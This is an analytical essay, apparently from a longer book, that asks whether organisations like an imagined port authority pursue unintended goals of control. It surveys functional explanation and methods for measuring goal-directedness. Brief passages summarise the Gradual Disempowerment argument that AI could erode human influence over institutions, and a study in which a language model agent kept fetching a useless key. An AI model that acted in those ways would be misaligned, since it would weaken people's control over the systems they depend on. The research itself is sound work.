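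The ship may be the best example of a goal that belongs to the whole and to none of the members, though it is rather artificial, because on most ships the captain knows where the ship is going. Something similar could happen at the port authority if a long-forgotten planning committee had written "secure all inland transport" into the software that ranks its investments. Each department might enter its figures and follow the ranking without knowing the aim, but we could find it by reading the software. If we found no such target anywhere in the port's plans, budgets and rules, Ismael's distinction would give us no reason to say that the port authority had a goal of control.

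### Economies that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, applies this kind of reasoning to whole societies. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If artificial intelligence could do most of this work more cheaply, each firm and agency would have a reason to rely on people less, and people would gradually lose influence over the institutions that govern their lives. This could happen even if no AI system tried to seize power.

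The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue and so have less need to please taxpayers. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has stayed responsive since, which suggests that dependence on taxpayers isn't the only thing that keeps a state responsive. The argument is a forecast and doesn't require an economy to have a goal. Ordinary competition between firms could be enough, as it was for the fish farms.

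### Which cases suit which explanation

Members' incentives explain an outcome best where no office or procedure brings the whole system together, as with house prices, the dirty lake and the linked American grid. In these cases we can derive the result from what each person or company wanted, and a system-level goal would add nothing that we could check. The control hypothesis is also most novel in these cases, because nobody planned the outcome.

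It is harder to explain what an organisation does by its members' incentives alone when it has a board, a voting rule or a shared plan. Someone who knows what each director wants can still wrongly predict what the board will do, and that knowledge is little help in predicting what will happen when the directors change. But the goals we find at the level of the organisation are mostly ones that somebody has proposed, voted on or written down.

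The port authority belongs mainly to this second group, and its three gains need different explanations. The directors voted to buy the railway, so explaining the purchase requires looking at their reasons, which may have included a larger budget. The engineers' own convenience and the state's shortage of inspectors are enough to explain the safety rules. We have found no vote, written target or single incentive behind the sequence as a whole, and three gains may not need a common explanation.

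## Does naming a system's purpose explain anything?

A quick way to give the port authority's three gains a common explanation is to say that its purpose must be control, because gaining control is what it did. The best-known slogan for this reasoning is the British management consultant Stafford Beer's "the purpose of a system is what it does". He used it in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) and in many later talks, including *What is cybernetics?* (Beer, 2002), an address at the University of Valladolid. He called it "bald fact" and a better starting point than good intentions, moral judgement or ignorance of the circumstances.

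Beer meant the slogan as a reply to people who describe a system by what they intend it to do. He saw no point in saying that a system exists to do something it constantly fails to do. If a company says it values safety but has a high accident rate, we learn more about the company from its accidents than from its safety policy.

Beer's own examples are partly jokes. A car company moved spare parts between its repair shops so slowly that other parts of his car broke down before his garage could mend the first fault. He guessed that the company wanted to limit the money tied up in parts, but to him it was a system for not supplying them. He also lived in west Wales, forty miles from a mainline station, and had to get there on a small diesel train full of noisy tourists, with no smoking carriage. He concluded that the purpose of the railway network was to discourage him from travelling by rail,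 and that the train's purpose was to stop him working or smoking on the way.

Beer admitted that these examples might be absurd, but thought they supported the idea that "purpose is imputed to a system by its observer". The owner of a shipping line might call the port authority a system for moving containers, a resident by the quay might call it a system for making noise at night, and someone else might call it a system for gaining control. In Beer's sense all three could be right, so the slogan gives no reason to prefer control to noise as an explanation of what the port authority did.

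### Two-thirds of the patients

In 2025 Scott Alexander, who wrote about the polluting fish farms, attacked the slogan that the purpose of a system is what it does. He argued that, by this logic, the purpose of a cancer hospital is to cure two-thirds of its patients, and the purpose of New York's buses is to emit carbon dioxide. He thought both claims were obviously false. The hospital tries to cure everyone it can, but cancer is hard to cure, and the buses exist to carry people and emit carbon dioxide as a side effect.

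Philosophers make the same distinctions. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functional explanation* notes that the heart both pumps blood and makes a noise, but making a noise isn't one of its functions. It adds that a thing can fail to perform its function. Taken literally, Beer's slogan rules out both side effects and failure.

Many readers told Alexander that he had missed the point, and he answered them in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, whose title uses the slogan's initials. The most popular defence was that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, it may be succeeding at another aim. Alexander agreed that this is worth considering, but he objected that the slogan applies this explanation to every case, when a system can also fail because the problem is hard or because people are working against each other.

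His best example is homelessness in San Francisco. As he understands it, some groups there build shelters, while others try to stop the police from forcing people into them. Each group does roughly what it claims to do, and their efforts partly cancel out. Someone who called all these groups one system whose purpose is to preserve homelessness would understand the city less well than before.

One reader insisted that the hospital's design does aim at 66 per cent, since a hospital meant to cure nearly everyone would look completely different. Alexander replied that if the managers were offered a cheap and easy way to raise the cure rate, they would eventually adopt it, but if the rate was about to reach 70 per cent and someone offered a way to bring it back down to 66, they would refuse at once. We can therefore predict what the hospital will do from the purpose "cure as many as possible"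 but not from "cure 66 per cent".

Another reader, Leah Libresco Sargeant, suggested asking whether a system would switch if it could have the good effect without the bad one. The hospital obviously would. We could ask whether the port authority would give up its railway if someone guaranteed that the trains would always run. Alexander liked the test but doubted that it always gives a single answer for a whole system. A charity's board, staff and donors might all be glad to stop paying its chief executive, while the chief executive would not. At the port, the engineers might willingly give up the railway, while the director credited with the big purchase might fight to keep it.

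Alexander conceded that talk of purpose makes sense for undesigned systems with no people in them, but that doesn't help much with firms and power grids, which are full of people. He is right about the slogan, though a failure that nobody corrects still needs explaining, as his opponents argue. The difficulty is inferring why something is there from an effect we can see.

### A railway or a fleet of lorries

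The philosopher Carl Hempel examined that step in *The Logic of Functional Analysis* (1959). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* names him and Nagel as the usual starting points for modern discussions of the subject. Hempel thought that a typical functional explanation amounts to an argument like this:

1. The port authority is working adequately.
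2. It can work adequately only if containers get inland.
3. If it owned a railway, containers would get inland.
4. Therefore, it owns a railway.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because containers could also go inland by lorry or barge, or on a railway somebody else owns, and the port would work just as well. Hempel called these substitutes functional equivalents. We could repair the argument by claiming that the port couldn't work without its own railway, but this is false of nearly every port. Or we could conclude only that the port has some way of getting containers inland, which is true but doesn't explain why it has its own railway.

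The same problem arises if the port authority needed control instead of transport. It could have gained control over the trains through a long lease, a veto in the contract or a seat on the railway's board, so its need for control would not explain why it bought the railway.

Hempel also noticed that the argument starts from the premise that the port is working adequately, so we can't use it to predict that a port in trouble will find a railway or any substitute for one. To predict that, we would need a separate claim that ports of this kind tend to get what they need, and an account of when they don't. We would also have to define "adequately" in a way that someone could check.

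In *Functional analysis*, Cummins (1975) thought that we name a thing's function to explain how a larger system manages to do something, not to explain why the thing is there, as most philosophers had assumed. For example, cranes fill a port's quay with cargo, the customs shed checks what passes through, and the railway clears the quay. Together these functions explain how the port can unload a large ship in a day, and the explanation is equally good however the port came to have its railway.

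### Elster's five conditions

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster set a demanding standard for anyone who does want to explain why something is there. In *Explaining Technical Change* (1983), he held that an effect explains a pattern of behaviour only if five conditions hold:

1. The behaviour produces the effect.
2. The effect benefits some group.
3. The people who produce the effect do not intend it.
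4. The group that benefits does not recognise the effect, or at least does not realise that the behaviour causes it.
5. The effect keeps the behaviour going, through a causal feedback loop that passes through the group.

Elster complained that many Marxists and sociologists showed only that something was useful to somebody, when the usefulness might be an accident. The middle conditions distinguish functional explanations from ordinary ones. If the directors bought the railway to gain control, their intention explains the purchase, and we don't need a function to explain it.

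The port authority could meet all five. Suppose it makes a habit of taking over whatever it depends on, because its directors like big purchases. Each purchase gives it more control over inland traffic, which cuts delays. Shorter delays bring in more ships, and the extra fees pay for the next purchase. Everybody at the port credits the new cranes. The habit would then continue because it increases the port authority's control, although nobody intended or noticed this effect. Differential persistence could supply another loop, if ports without the habit closed more often.

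The loop would break if there were no other port within 300 miles. Ships would come even if there were delays, and the fees would come in whoever controlled the trains. The port authority might still have a railway that gave it control, but that control would no longer explain anything.

Even when the loop works, it can't explain the first purchase. In a chapter of *Analytical Marxism* (Roemer, 1986), Elster points out that a functional explanation has to be about a pattern of behaviour, because an action's effects can only influence what the system does later. The claim that the port authority bought the railway because this increased its control is about a single event, and the control came afterwards. On his account, control could at most explain why the port authority has kept the railway and gone on buying similar things.

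Elster also warned that a writer can usually find a benefit by choosing when to stop following the consequences. Buying the railway might leave the port authority dependent on its bank for ten years but in a strong position after twenty. A writer can also choose who counts as the beneficiary, since the purchase could be bad for the port authority but good for the town. Anyone testing the explanation has to choose the period and the beneficiary before looking at the results.

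He was not persuaded that selection must provide some loop, as it does in biology. He thought institutions seldom get close to the arrangement that would suit them best, because they adapt slowly and their surroundings change fast.

### A law without a mechanism

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought we could have a functional explanation without knowing about any loop. He wanted this to be possible because of how he read Marx. In Cohen's reading, Marx held that societies have the economic structures they do because those structures help their productive powers grow, but Marx had not described a mechanism in much detail. Roemer's collection reprints the relevant chapter of Cohen's *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978).

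Cohen's answer to the problem about time was that, before the port authority bought the railway, it was already true that buying it would increase the authority's control. That fact could help cause the purchase, although the control gained afterward could not.

He imagined an industry in which factories grow just when larger factories would be cheaper to run, and not otherwise. It would be reasonable to conclude that they grow because growth cuts costs, even if we had no idea how the one led to the other. In the same way, someone who has never heard of oxygen can be sure that a match lit because somebody struck it. Cohen called the missing part of the story an elaboration, and described four kinds, which at the port might look like this:

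- Purposive: the directors see that the railway would increase the port authority's control, and buy it for that reason.
- Darwinian: ports buy railways for all sorts of reasons, and those that gain control by it outlast the others.
- Lamarckian: the port's staff deal with the railway every day and gradually take over its decisions, until the sale is a formality.
- Self-deceiving: the directors want control but tell themselves that they are rescuing a local line.

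Elster would not count the purposive version as functional, and it is of little use to anyone who thinks systems seek control without intent.

In place of a mechanism, Cohen relied on what he called a consequence law. For ports, it would say that if a port is in a situation where buying its railway would increase its control, then it goes on to buy its railway. Elster abbreviates laws of this kind as:

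If (if A, then B), then A

Here A is the purchase and B is the increase in control. The "if" inside the brackets has to describe what buying the railway would cause. In elementary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, and on that reading the whole formula is equivalent to A. It would mean that every port buys its railway, whatever the effect on its control.

Cohen was clear that needing something and having it is not enough to show that the need explains the having. He imagined ten communities without a religion, all close to collapse. A prophet visits each of them, and one community accepts his teaching because people there like his looks. The other nine perish. The surviving community needed a religion and has one, but the need isn't why it has one. Requiring a consequence law correctly rules out that explanation, since the other nine communities had the same need and didn't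 get a religion.

A consequence law can also be true without explaining anything, as Elster showed with an example adapted from the historian Paul Veyne. In the ancient world, the poor often resigned themselves to their position because that was more comfortable than resenting what they could not change. Their resignation was useful to their rulers, and it occurred precisely where it was most useful, in very unequal societies. The law "Whenever resignation would be useful to the rulers, resignation occurs" would therefore be true, but extreme inequality would explain both the resignation and its usefulness.

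The same thing could easily happen with ports. Suppose 100 ports could each buy a railway, and the state offers half of them a grant to do so. It offers most of the grants in regions where it has let the roads decay, and these are also the places where owning a railway gives a port the most control. The invented results are:

| | Ports where buying would increase control | Ports where it would not |
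|---|---|---|
| Grant offered | 36 of 40 bought | 9 of 10 bought |
| No grant | 1 of 10 bought | 4 of 40 bought |
| All ports | 37 of 50 bought | 13 of 50 bought |

Nine in ten ports bought if they had a grant and one in ten if they didn't, whether or not buying would increase their control. The bottom row shows ports nearly three times as likely to buy when it would increase their control, but only because a larger share of those ports had grants, so it isn't good evidence for a looser version of the law.

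Elster had thought that the only way to improve a functional explanation was to find the mechanism, but by 1986 he conceded to Cohen that following the consequences further could also improve it. Suppose we know that social mobility occurs whenever it would make a regime more prosperous. We might then discover that prosperity makes the regime more legitimate and creates openings for able people to rise. This strengthens the explanation even if we don't yet know that legitimacy makes people want to rise instead of rebel. If we follow the consequences all the way back to social mobility, we have an ordinary causal explanation. Elster still thought that looking for the mechanism was the only practical way to do research.

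Schwartz, in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism*, argues that Elster's insistence on mechanisms is a better foundation for functional explanation than Cohen's laws. The 100 ports suggest why, because nobody could have read the right answer off the bottom row. Cohen is still right that good evidence can come before a mechanism, but the control hypothesis doesn't have a consequence law yet. The studies that Drees and Heugens pooled found correlations of around 0.1 between dependence and the ties that organisations form, which is far too weak to support a law that ties form "whenever" they would reduce dependence.

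### An offer that never came

Elster raised a further objection to consequence laws. Suppose the subjects of ancient rulers submitted of their own accord, but the rulers would have persuaded them to submit if they hadn't. The usefulness of submission would then have guaranteed it, but would not explain why the subjects submitted, because the rulers never had to persuade them.

Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, argues that an unused mechanism of this kind explains why a pattern is robust, even if it doesn't explain how the pattern began or what has kept it going so far. In one of his examples, a ball rolls in a straight line between two rows of posts without touching them. The posts have no effect on its path, but they would have stopped a gust of wind from sending it far off course. Pettit calls the social version virtual selection.

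He thinks economists already rely on something similar. Most people act from habit or custom, and would work out what is in their interest only if the habit began to harm them a lot. Their self-interest explains why the habit would survive some changes but not others.

Suppose the port authority bought its railway because a director wanted credit for a big purchase, and has kept it because nobody has thought of selling. The railway is worth 30 million dollars as a business, and controlling the timetable also saves the port authority 15 million in trade. If a buyer offered 40 million, the board would look into it, find that selling would lose this trade, and refuse. If owning the railway gave it no control of the timetable, the board would accept. Control therefore explains why the port authority would keep the railway if offered between 30 and 45 million dollars, though it would sell for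 more than that.

This may be the most promising account for the control hypothesis, because it allows a system's behaviour to depend on control when nobody is thinking about control. But if an offer arrived, the board would refuse it on purpose, so the account replaces actual intent with hypothetical intent. It is also easy to abuse, since anyone can claim that a practice would survive a challenge that nobody has made. To support the claim, we would need to find ports that did receive offers and check whether they sold the railways that gave them no control and kept the ones that gave them control.

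### Where the explanation goes in a circle

Unlike a circular argument, a feedback loop is a sequence of steps, any of which might fail to happen. The port authority buys a railway in one year, has fewer delays in the next, collects more fees in the year after that and then buys a dredging company.

The explanation "It bought the railway because this increased its control" becomes circular most easily if we follow Beer's slogan that a system's purpose is what it does. We see that the port authority keeps acquiring things, say that its purpose is control, and then give that purpose as the reason it bought the railway. If its purpose is just what it does, we have said only that it acquires things because it acquires things. Molière made fun of doctors who gave the same kind of explanation, that opium sends people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Cohen's version avoids this, because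 we could establish from contracts and timetables that a purchase would increase a port's control even if the port never made it.

The statement can also be circular because of what we mean by control. If controlling a railway means owning it, then buying the railway is itself the increase in control and can't be its cause. The statement then fails Elster's first condition, which requires one thing to produce another. To keep the two distinct, we would need a measure of control other than ownership, such as who decides which trains run when the port wants containers moved and the mines want coal moved. A port authority could own a railway and still have that decision go against it every time, if a regulator set the timetable.

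*POSIWID*, an essay on Beer's slogan, claims that any system under selection pressure must have survival as its purpose, since systems that don't put survival first soon disappear. The essay then drops the word "purpose" and says more carefully that things continue "because they do things that can continue". It rightly calls this a tautology. The idea can be tested only if we say beforehand which things help a system continue, so that we could find a system that does them and still fails, or one that lasts without doing them.

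A supporter of the control hypothesis makes the same mistake by counting anything that kept a port open, even selling its railway, as a kind of control. Every surviving port would then have exercised control by definition, so the hypothesis would teach us nothing about ports.

To avoid these problems, we would need to know, before any purchase, how much control each port had and how much the railway would add. We would also need some ports that would gain no control from the purchase, and a reason to think they were otherwise similar. The port authority story includes one purchase that increased control, but no record of how the authority behaved when a purchase would not have done so.

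## How could a real system-level goal be told from an imagined one?

Most people who read the port authority's history would see a purpose in it before learning what it did when a purchase brought no control. People readily see purposes, even in things that can't have any. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of a large triangle, a small triangle and a circle moving around a rectangle with a section that opened and closed. They asked 34 of the students to write down what happened, and only one described it in geometric terms. *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction* reports that most viewers told a connected story about human actions. According to *Perceiving animacy from kinematics*, the stories were also remarkably consistent, and described the shapes as shy, brave or aggressive. In a later study, even 12-month-old babies expected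 coloured dots on a screen to pursue goals, and were surprised when they didn't.

The viewers were wrong to see intentions in the triangles, but Heider and Simmel had purposes of their own when they chose every movement in the film. An observer could make a similar mistake by crediting the port authority with aims that belong to its director. How readily people see intentions also varies. *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution* notes that viewers' use of words for intentions depends on whether the shapes bounce about at random or move together.

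The psychologist Pascal Wagner-Egger and his colleagues (2018) surveyed students in Switzerland and found a modest correlation between seeing purposes in natural events and believing conspiracy theories. Their second survey, in France, found that creationists were more likely to believe conspiracy theories. Why Evolution Is True's *Teleological views promote not just creationism but conspiracy theories* (2018) reports 157 participants in the first survey and 1,252 in the second. Swissinfo's *Convinced the moon landing was a hoax?* reports a third survey, of about 700 people online.

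The most detailed results come from a regression that included several traits at once. Believing that the universe and human life have a purpose predicted creationism with a standardised coefficient of 0.55 and conspiracy beliefs with a coefficient of 0.23. Attributing consciousness to non-living things and rejecting science were slightly stronger predictors of conspiracy beliefs, at 0.32 and 0.30. Why Evolution Is True attributes these figures to the French survey, but Swissinfo mentions purpose in nature only for the other two surveys, so the figures probably come from the online one.

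*Teleology and Conspiracy Thinking* (2018), a critical post about the press coverage, rightly objected to headlines claiming that scientists had found the reason people believe in conspiracies. The findings were correlations, and the tendency to see purpose wasn't the strongest predictor. Influence can also run the other way. In an experiment in *Connecting the dots*, people who had seen material in favour of conspiracy theories found more patterns in world events than people who had seen material against them, by about a third of a standard deviation. A book about systems with a will of their own might affect its readers similarly.

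A strong impression of purpose is very weak evidence that the purpose is real, because people would probably have that impression either way. This doesn't show that any particular purpose is imaginary. A homing torpedo does have a goal, and someone who sees purposes everywhere will be right about it. The control hypothesis also differs from a conspiracy theory because, under that hypothesis, nobody planned the result.

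### What a purpose has to earn

Daniel Dennett proposed a standard for deciding when to attribute a goal. We take what he called the intentional stance when we predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Doing so is justified if it lets us predict behaviour that we would miss with a simpler description.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) compares goal-based and mechanical descriptions of several systems. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws predict the whole path more easily. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "If the room is too cold, start heating" and "Keep the room close to the set temperature" are about equally simple and predict the same things. A mechanical description of a program that plays the board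 game Go would be an enormous list of numbers, whereas "It wants to win" is short and lets us predict a lot about its next move.

Dennett also imagined Martians who could use physics alone to predict everything a stockbroker does. They would foresee every movement of the broker's fingers as he ordered some shares. But they would miss that he could have placed the same order by telephone, by letter or through a colleague, and that the market would have reacted the same way.

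By this standard, the claim that the port authority will do whatever most increases its control must lead to a prediction that doesn't also follow from the claim that it accepts whatever the state hands over.

One objection is that this makes goals depend on who is looking. If the Martians don't need the broker's desires to predict him, does he have any? *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that we can't decide whether something is an agent without first making several choices, including where to draw its boundary and what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal. Any system with outputs can be described as pursuing some goal, the paper argues. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having that goal.

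Dennett replied to this kind of objection in "Real Patterns" (1991). He held that a pattern exists, whether or not anyone has noticed it, if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. Suppose someone arranges 900 dots in black and white bars, then flips the color of some of the dots at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If they flipped one dot in ten, we could say "bars" and list the exceptions in only about 420 bits. If they flipped half the dots, listing the exceptions would take all 900 bits, so by Dennett's test the pattern would no longer exist.

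Dennett accepted that two people can use different patterns to describe the same data without either being wrong, perhaps because one of them tolerates more errors for the sake of simplicity. How well a description works is still not up to the person who chooses it.

This is a good answer to the charge that goals exist only in the observer's mind, though it leaves the observer a lot of freedom. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse that runs towards some cheese wants that piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Similarly, the port authority might be pursuing this railway, control of inland traffic, control in general, or fewer delays. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A more modest conclusion is that we have to write down the goal before looking at the behaviour, then test it against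 other goals that would explain the same record.

Meeting Dennett's standard would support the as-if claim but not the explanatory claim, since a bonus scheme could still have caused all the purchases.

### Pushing against the system

The American engineer William Powers described a more active test in *Behavior* (1973). He demonstrated it with two rubber bands knotted together. Two people each hold a free end, and one secretly decides to keep the knot over a mark on the table. When the other person pulls, the first pulls back by the same amount. Someone who watched only their hands would see one person mirroring the other, but the knot hardly moves, which reveals the goal.

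The test has four steps:

1. Guess which variable the system is controlling.
2. Work out how far a disturbance would move that variable if nothing opposed it.
3. Apply the disturbance. If the variable moves about that far, the guess was wrong.
4. If it moves much less, find out what the system did to oppose the disturbance, and check that the opposition stops when the system can't sense the variable.

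The last step excludes the marble in the bowl, which returns to the bottom without sensing anything.

Suppose 90 per cent of the trains that the port authority requests run when it wants them. A regulator then gives half of the authority's slots to the inland mines, which would cut the figure to 45 per cent if the authority did nothing. If it went to court, won most of the slots back and returned to 85 per cent, that would suggest it is controlling the timetable. If it instead accepted the new timetable and hired enough lorries to keep containers moving as fast as before, it would be holding delay steady and would have shown little interest in controlling the railway.

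Powers's test finds variables that a system holds at some level, whereas the control hypothesis is about systems that seek more control. We would therefore have to test how a system responds to gains as well as losses. If the regulator gave the port authority twice as many slots as it had asked for, an organisation that aimed only to run a reliable service would let the spare ones lapse, while one that aimed for as much control as possible would keep them all. The court case alone can't tell us which aim the port authority has, because resisting a loss is consistent with both.

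### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's standard into a calculation. They compared two kinds of description of a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The first treats the triangle as a "device" that reacts to what is in front of it and to its own last move, for instance by turning right at a wall. The second treats it as an "agent" that heads for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. They gave both kinds even odds at the start, then used Bayes' rule to update the odds according to how probable the triangle's moves were under each.

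They scored each description by the negative logarithm of that probability, so a lower score means a better prediction:

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the difference was almost 7, which favoured the agent by about 940 to 1. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took an inefficient route, because the balloon was hard to reach and few reactive rules would have led there.

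For the random walk, the calculation put the chance of a device at 92 per cent. But giving each of the four possible moves at each step a probability of a quarter would have scored 138.6, better than either description. The method can be used to compare two descriptions, but not to establish whether either is any good.

To apply this comparison to the port authority, we would need a list of its decisions that included the opportunities it declined. Under the device description, the authority might follow the rules "Accept any duty the state hands over" and "Buy any supplier that is about to close". Under the agent description, it would choose whichever available option most increased its control. A small difference in how well the descriptions predict each decision adds up over many decisions. If the agent description gave each of 20 actual decisions a probability of 60 per cent and the device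 description gave each 50 per cent, even odds would become about 38 to 1 in favour of the agent description. The comparison works only if we fix both descriptions before we look at the decisions.

### Changing what an action does

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, found two faults in Orseau and colleagues' approach. First, if a system makes only one simple choice, there is too little behaviour for one description to be much shorter than another. Second, the approach considers only what the system actually does, so it might attribute a goal to something that is useful by accident. Their example is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

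"Discovering Agents" defines agents roughly as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to make a profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

In another of their examples, a mouse on a patch of ice can set off to the left or the right. It goes the way it intended three times in four and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, so the mouse gets it 70 per cent of the time if it sets off to the right and 30 per cent if it sets off to the left. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips the wrong way three times in four, those percentages are reversed. A mouse that wants cheese should then learn to set off to the left, while a mouse that just likes turning right would keep turning right.

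Both mice behave the same way until someone changes the ice. The mouse must be able to learn about the change, perhaps through repeated trials. Otherwise, we couldn't infer anything about what it wants from its failure to adapt.

A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on whenever the room was cold, making the room colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, although the thermostat alone is not.

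This distinction is useful for ports. Suppose a new law lets the regulator set all railway timetables, so buying a railway no longer brings control, and every port authority knows this. If the authorities stop buying railways within a year or two, somebody probably decided to stop. If existing ports keep buying railways but ports founded later do not, the adaptation comes from the process that creates and removes ports. Only this slower change would look like a goal that nobody intends, and even then we would have to check that the new ports' founders hadn't decided against buying railways because of the law.

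### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also builds on Dennett. It scores a system by how much better we can predict its choices if we assume that it pursues a particular goal, with whatever degree of competence fits best, than if we guess at random. A mouse that chooses between two directions and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

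We can try this on the 100 invented ports, half of which had a grant to buy a railway. If the goal was control, a port should have bought a railway only when that would increase its control. This correctly predicts what 74 of the 100 ports did, which gives a score of about 0.12. If the goal was collecting grants, a port should have bought a railway only when it had a grant. This correctly predicts what 90 of them did, which gives a score of about 0.37. The score for control is positive because control predicts the purchases better than tossing a coin, but it is a worse explanation than collecting grants.

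The score has some other properties that matter here:

- It gets lower as the goal gets easier. In an experiment with an agent crossing a grid, MacDermott and colleagues widened the target from one square to four, and reaching it became weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. If nearly everything that a port could do would increase its control, an increase in control would tell us very little.
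- It is just as high for a system that always avoids something as for one that always seeks it. A port that shed control at every opportunity would get the maximum score for control, so we also have to check the direction.
- It depends on what we measure. With a flexible enough choice of goals, any completely predictable system gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. This is the circularity of Beer's slogan in mathematical form.

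MacDermott and colleagues also proved that if a system's decisions affect a distant goal only through some nearer variable, the system will appear at least as directed towards the nearer variable as towards the distant goal. Suppose the port authority wants only to survive, and its decisions affect its survival only through the control they bring. It will then appear to seek control at least as much as survival. More data of the same kind won't help distinguish the two goals, so we need cases in which the decision that brings the most control is not the one that best serves survival.

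The method requires trying out different policies in the system's environment, which nobody can do with a port. Rajcic and Søgaard add that the calculation soon becomes intractable when several agents respond to one another, as a port, a railway and a ministry do. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) deals with a different problem, that a system may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability. It uses smaller tasks to estimate what each AI model can do, then measures how fully the model uses those abilities on a larger task. Similarly, we should find out whether a port authority could have afforded a railway before counting it as uninterested.

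### Three changes at the port

The control hypothesis could mean that systems seek control only while it helps them survive, or that they came to seek it because it helped them survive and now seek it whether or not it helps. The table compares the predictions of both versions with those of two rival explanations. One is that managers expand the port because their pay depends on its size, and the other is that the port just carries on as before.

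| Change | Control while it helps survival | Control regardless | Pay for size | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The railway stops mattering to the port's survival | Stops spending on it, and sells if it gets a good offer | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Managers' pay no longer depends on the port's size | Goes on seeking control that protects it | Goes on seeking control | Stops expanding | Carries on |
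| Handing the safety rules back to the state would make the port safer | Hands them back | Keeps them | Keeps them only if they bring in money | Keeps them |

The railway might stop mattering because a new canal carries containers inland more cheaply. If the port authority keeps it anyway, that is evidence, though not very strong, against the version in which control is sought only while it helps. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had an AI model find its way across a grid to a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, it still fetched the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Because a behaviour can mostly disappear when it stops being useful but still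 persist in some cases, we should compare how many ports keep their railways before and after such a change, instead of relying on one port.

Changing managers' pay is informative only if we separate size from control. A warehouse 300 miles inland makes the port authority bigger but gives it little control over others, while a veto over the railway's timetable gives it a lot of control without making it bigger. If the managers were expanding the port for their pay, they should lose interest in warehouses once their pay no longer depends on its size, and they shouldn't have cared much about vetoes even before the change. A port that seeks control should keep pursuing vetoes however its managers are paid.

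Control and survival could conflict over the safety rules. Suppose whoever drafts the rules is liable for accidents, and one bad accident would bankrupt the port authority. The state offers to take back both the drafting and the liability. A supporter of the control hypothesis has to say beforehand whether the port authority will accept. If they say it will, "It does what keeps it open" predicts the same decision without mentioning control. If they say it will refuse, the hypothesis is much bolder, since it predicts that ports will sometimes bankrupt themselves to keep control.

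The table gives the same predictions for a port that seeks control regardless of survival and for one that acts from habit. We could distinguish them by looking at what a port does when it can no longer get control in its usual way. If the law forbade ports to buy railways, a port that bought them out of habit would stop, but one that sought control would look for another way to get it, such as a long lease.

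Governments, for their own reasons, reform public-sector pay, build canals and move responsibility for safety from one body to another. Researchers would need to rely on changes like these, because nobody is going to alter a port's liabilities just to test a theory about systems. They could compare the ports affected by each change with similar ports that were unaffected.

### Results that would count against it

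The pattern claim would fail if ports, including those that have closed, turned out to lose control over their surroundings as often as they gained it. The as-if claim would fail if a simpler rule, such as "The port accepts whatever the state hands over", predicted new decisions just as well. The explanatory claim would be seriously weakened if ports kept buying railways at the same rate long after the purchases had stopped bringing control. It would also be weakened if ports stopped seeking even useful vetoes as soon as their managers' pay no longer depended on size.

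A supporter could avoid all these results by counting both buying and selling a railway as seeking control. But suppose a port's managers have to decide ten times whether to expand or retreat. This version of the claim gives us no reason to expect either choice, so we can only give each a probability of a half, and our predictions will be no better than a coin toss whatever the managers decide.

A forecast that the port will expand with a probability of 80 per cent could score worse than a coin toss. If the port expands in eight of the ten decisions, the forecast beats the coin by 0.19 per decision on MacDermott and colleagues' scale. If it expands in only five, the forecast does worse than the coin by 0.22 per decision.

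The hypothesis can still allow for retreat if it predicts when retreat should happen. Orseau and colleagues faced a similar problem with a triangle that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When they allowed only one goal, the agent description scored 92.1 and the device description 64.5, where lower is better. When they allowed rare changes of goal, the agent description's score improved to 30.3. This flexibility spread its predictions over more possible paths, but it predicted the triangle's moves well enough to outweigh that disadvantage.

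A supporter might predict that a port will expand when most of its delays come from one supplier that is cheap to buy, and retreat when most come from the weather. We could check this against the port's delay records. If a port responded to a run of bad storms by buying another railway, that would count against the prediction.
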